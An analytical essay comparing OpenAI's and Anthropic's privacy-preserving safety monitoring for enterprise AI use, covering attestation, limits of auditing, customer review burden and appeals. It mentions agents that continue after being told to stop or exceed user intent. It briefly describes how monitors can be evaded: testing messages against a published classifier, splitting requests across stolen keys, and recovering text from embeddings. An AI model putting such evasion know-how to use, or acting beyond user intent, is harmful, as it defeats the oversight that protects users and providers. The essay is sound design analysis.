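OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. The rollout began in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report from the Russian technology site iXBT.

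OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how this monitoring works. The customer's application sends a request as usual, and OpenAI's existing filters check that interaction on its own. The prompt and reply then go into encrypted storage that the customer controls. Automated software reads related interactions together, looking for patterns such as someone repeatedly probing the safeguards or an agent that carries on after the user has told it to stop.

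If the software finds a problem, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity, not the conversation's text, and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who wants to appeal checks its own records and chooses what to show OpenAI.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical details were not yet public. OpenAI promised a white paper for September, and its developer documentation now cites one. The documentation also describes a second arrangement, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, for some customers whose zero data retention OpenAI has withdrawn. OpenAI keeps their text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and excludes those logs from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

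In August, OpenAI said that when it hosted the storage, the customer would control the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy. The documentation for Private Retention mentions encryption but not who holds the keys, and the exception for legal requirements suggests that OpenAI can make the text readable. If so, the protection depends partly on OpenAI's policy, and a preservation order like the one in the New York Times case could apply to those logs.

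### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September and opened a public beta on 23 November. Anthropic transfers prompts and replies to the customer's cloud storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). The records can also include the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

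The text stays in the customer's storage for 30 days. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the customer holds the keys, and that the cloud service occasionally scans the stored data with Anthropic's software for 15 minutes at a time. The scans look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what the user intended.

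A suspicious pattern produces a Safety Case, a record listing the harm category, case status and identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or replies (see also Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't open the transcripts. The customer's security team reviews them and reports back.

It is less clear how the team reads the flagged records. Exame reports that the records are stored in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly. The team could match the identifiers to the shop's or bank's ordinary application logs, or Anthropic could provide a separate way to open flagged records. A customer that relies on its own logs but hasn't kept any would receive an alert without a conversation to review.

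These scans also come after the event, so they can help the shop recognise the next attempt but cannot hold a refund.

### How the two systems compare

The table covers each company's version with customer-controlled storage.

| Question | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the text? | Infrastructure the customer controls | The customer's cloud account, for 30 days |
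| Who holds the keys? | The customer controls the encrypted storage | The customer |
| What software may read it? | OpenAI's automated review | Anthropic's scanning software, run by the cloud service |
| What leaves after a flag? | Category and severity go to OpenAI, and the full alert to the customer | An alert and metadata go to Anthropic, and a Safety Case to the customer |

The designs are very similar, and the first two answers are good in both. The software is the weaker point, because it also determines how much the last answer reveals. A category reveals little only if the list of categories is harmless. If a provider added one for merger negotiations, an alert containing only that category would disclose the most valuable fact in a bank's conversation. Neither company has suggested doing this, but the customer needs a way to check what the software looks for, and neither the storage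 location nor the key provides one.

### What confidential computing can prove

Encryption ordinarily protects data in storage and on the network. Software has to decrypt the data to work on it, and an administrator of the machine could then copy it. Confidential computing addresses this with a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the processor isolates from the rest. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that even the operating system's kernel cannot read the environment's memory, and that debugging tools do not work inside it.

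A customer can check such an environment through remote attestation. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The customer's software verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they match, the software sends the customer's data, encrypted so that only that environment can decrypt it. In a white paper on the private processing it built for WhatsApp, Meta relies on this check to limit what the data can be used for, since nobody can secretly replace the approved code with code that has another purpose.

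Attestation can prove that the hardware is genuine and which code it is running, but not that the code does what the company claims. To check that, someone has to read the source code, build the program and confirm that its fingerprint matches that of the running code. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system of this type, points out that outsiders can hardly verify Google's Private AI Compute, because Google has released neither the source code nor the compiled program.

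Monitors are harder to check than most software. A classifier's behaviour depends on millions of learned parameters, and a matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed them. An outsider would have to test the classifier on many examples to learn what it flags, and could still miss a category they didn't think to test. Publishing the parameters would help auditors, but it would also let attackers test messages on a private copy until they found some that it didn't flag.

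Even a sound design can contain mistakes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit that found a genuine attestation from one connection could be reused on another, so a customer might have accepted another machine's attestation as proof about the one it was connected to. Meta fixed this by including a random value from each new connection in the attestation. Before launch, it fully resolved 16 issues, partly resolved four, and deliberately left eight minor ones.

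An audit can also leave out parts of a system. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days auditing Google's Private AI Compute, but excluded the phone apps and the platform based on AMD's technology for isolating virtual machines. A customer would need other evidence about those parts.

OpenAI began a closed test of a related product, Private Inference, in November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as keeping prompts and replies encrypted while the model processes them in attested environments. Both safeguards systems concern the text after the model has replied, so Private Inference covers a gap in them. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* notes that only a small group of companies has access so far, with no date for a wider launch.

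If the provider cannot see the conversation, a session-level monitor has to run inside the sealed environment with the model. This is feasible. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* describes a chat service in which only a violation flag and the conversation's identifier leave the environment. The category of the violation stays inside, so Tinfoil learns very little about the conversation, but it also cannot tell an account flagged for fraud from one flagged for something much worse.

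In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that attestation can give stronger guarantees than a policy alone, and lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the challenges. Updates are difficult because every new version of a monitor has a new fingerprint, and a monitor needs a new version whenever someone discovers a new kind of attack. The customer can examine each version before accepting it, but is unprotected against the new attack in the meantime. Alternatively, it can accept whatever the provider or an auditor approves, but this requires much of the trust that attestation was supposed to replace.

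### Conversations outside the protection

US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Its classifiers scan images as customers upload them, and OpenAI keeps any flagged image for manual review, even under zero data retention. If a classifier wrongly flagged a hospital's clinical photograph, a reviewer would therefore see the patient's image.

Consumer plans are not covered either. The Next Web lists ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans among those whose data settings stay the same, and Exame distinguishes Anthropic's system from the privacy controls on personal Claude accounts. Consumer users, who have the least power to negotiate over their data, therefore have to rely on the provider's ordinary terms.

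Eligible businesses also lose the protection if they use certain features. Anthropic's system covers requests through its Messages API, but not uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of its hosted agents. OpenAI excludes its stored-conversation service, among others, from zero data retention. A developer who uses that service to avoid resending old messages loses the protection, perhaps without noticing.

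### The customer as reviewer

Both systems move work to the customer. Anthropic charges nothing for its safeguards, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storing, reading and writing the data. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, told Metz that the company expects these fees to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already spend on cloud storage. A rough calculation supports this. A million requests a day at 100 kilobytes each come to 3 terabytes over 30 days, which would cost about $60 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte, excluding charges for reading and writing.

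Review is much more expensive. If the monitor flagged 0.05% of those requests, the share that Anthropic's weapons classifiers would have refused, the customer would have 500 flags a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 42 hours, a full day's work for about five people. A monitor that groups related requests into cases should raise far fewer alerts, but a small firm may have nobody to review them. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Wells Fargo's security chief said the system was exactly what the bank had asked for. But Wells Fargo has a security department, so its satisfaction is weak evidence that the system would suit a company of twelve people.

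How well a customer can police misuse depends mostly on who is responsible for it. If a thief has stolen the company's key, the company wants to know because it is the victim, and it can quickly confirm that none of its staff sent the requests, which the provider could not do. The company also wants to know if an employee is using the model against it, but the alert has to go to somebody other than that employee. In a small firm, the employee who manages the alerts may be the one misusing the model.

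The arrangement is much weaker when the company benefits from the misuse. A manager whose sales team has used an agent to collect a rival's customer records has a reason to close the case as routine research. If somebody founded the company to misuse the model, its review is worthless.

The provider still sees the alerts and can suspend the account, but it can't easily tell a dishonest reviewer from an honest one. Even an honest reviewer may dismiss nine in ten serious alerts. Snowflake's reviewers, who had no apparent reason to hide anything, judged 92% of the sessions in their sample to be authorised work. An outside auditor, bound by the customer's confidentiality rules, could read a random sample of the dismissed cases and tell the provider only how many were wrongly dismissed. Otherwise the provider has to depend on choosing trustworthy customers, and both companies limit these systems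 to organisations they consider eligible.

An attacker could also divide the work between stolen keys from two companies. Each company's store would then contain half the requests, and each half might look harmless on its own. To compare the text, the provider would need software that reads both stores, which a customer such as a bank might well refuse to allow. If the provider can compare only alerts, it can connect the two halves only if both have triggered one. Abdullahi describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which attackers already divided tasks among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

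### Keeping a score or a vector instead of the text

A simpler idea is to delete the text and store only the monitor's conversation state. The most private form of that state is a running score. A score rounded to two decimal places has 101 possible values, or less than seven bits of information, so nobody could reconstruct a conversation from it. It could still harm an employee, because a score of 0.93 for cyber misuse next to their name amounts to an accusation, even if it reveals nothing they wrote.

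A vector preserves more of the information a monitor needs to connect sessions, so it also reveals more. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) tried to recover text from embeddings alone. Their program guessed a text, then repeatedly compared the guess's embedding with the stored one and corrected the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word and could extract patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Longer passages were harder to recover exactly.

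The attack program needs access to the embedding model to test its guesses. An outsider who stole only the vectors would find the attack harder, but the company that runs the monitor already has the model. Storing embeddings therefore does little to protect users from the provider.

The result doesn't transfer directly to DeepContext's state vector, which blends many messages and loses some details. But the vector is large enough to hold a whole short conversation. Its 2,048 numbers take up 4,096 bytes at two bytes each, whereas a conversation of five 40-token messages has fewer than 1,000 characters. Training probably discards most wording that has no bearing on safety, but the details it keeps may be the ones that someone who asked about overdoses would least like anybody to recover. An operator should protect a stored vector as carefully as a transcript.

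Zero data retention already allows some data derived from a prompt to outlast the request. OpenAI may keep encrypted numerical data that the model has computed from a prompt on the machines that process requests for up to 24 hours, after which it deletes the data. It does this to save time by not repeating calculations, rather than for monitoring.

Vectors also go out of date when the operator retrains its detector, because the new version encodes conversations differently and the operator can't recalculate the old vectors without the text. An operator that updates its detector every month would lose its history each time, unless it kept running the old version alongside the new one.

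### Appeals without the text

A score is hard to challenge without its transcript, because a reviewer can accept or ignore it but cannot correct it. The same problem applies to scores kept without transcripts in the safety records that Anthropic may keep for seven years.

Customer-held storage avoids this, because the text still exists. But to convince OpenAI that a flag was wrong, the business may have to give up some privacy by handing over the conversation that looked worst. A law firm might be unable to do that without breaking its duty to a client, and would then have to ask OpenAI to take its word. Anthropic's September announcement does not describe an appeal process. Anthropic has a form for reporting or appealing against its real-time cybersecurity blocks, but those are a separate safeguard.

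In both systems, the right to appeal also belongs to the business. An employee whose conversation caused the alert has to persuade their employer to appeal, and the employer may be able to read the conversation and may have its own reasons for accepting the flag.

A provider that wants to delete everything could instead give each user a digitally signed copy of the conversation when it ends. A wrongly flagged user could submit the copy with an appeal, and the provider could use the signature to confirm that nobody had altered the text. This would work only for users who save their copies. Somebody who had spread an attack over ten sessions could submit only the most harmless-looking one, so the provider would also need to keep a list of the sessions each flag concerned.
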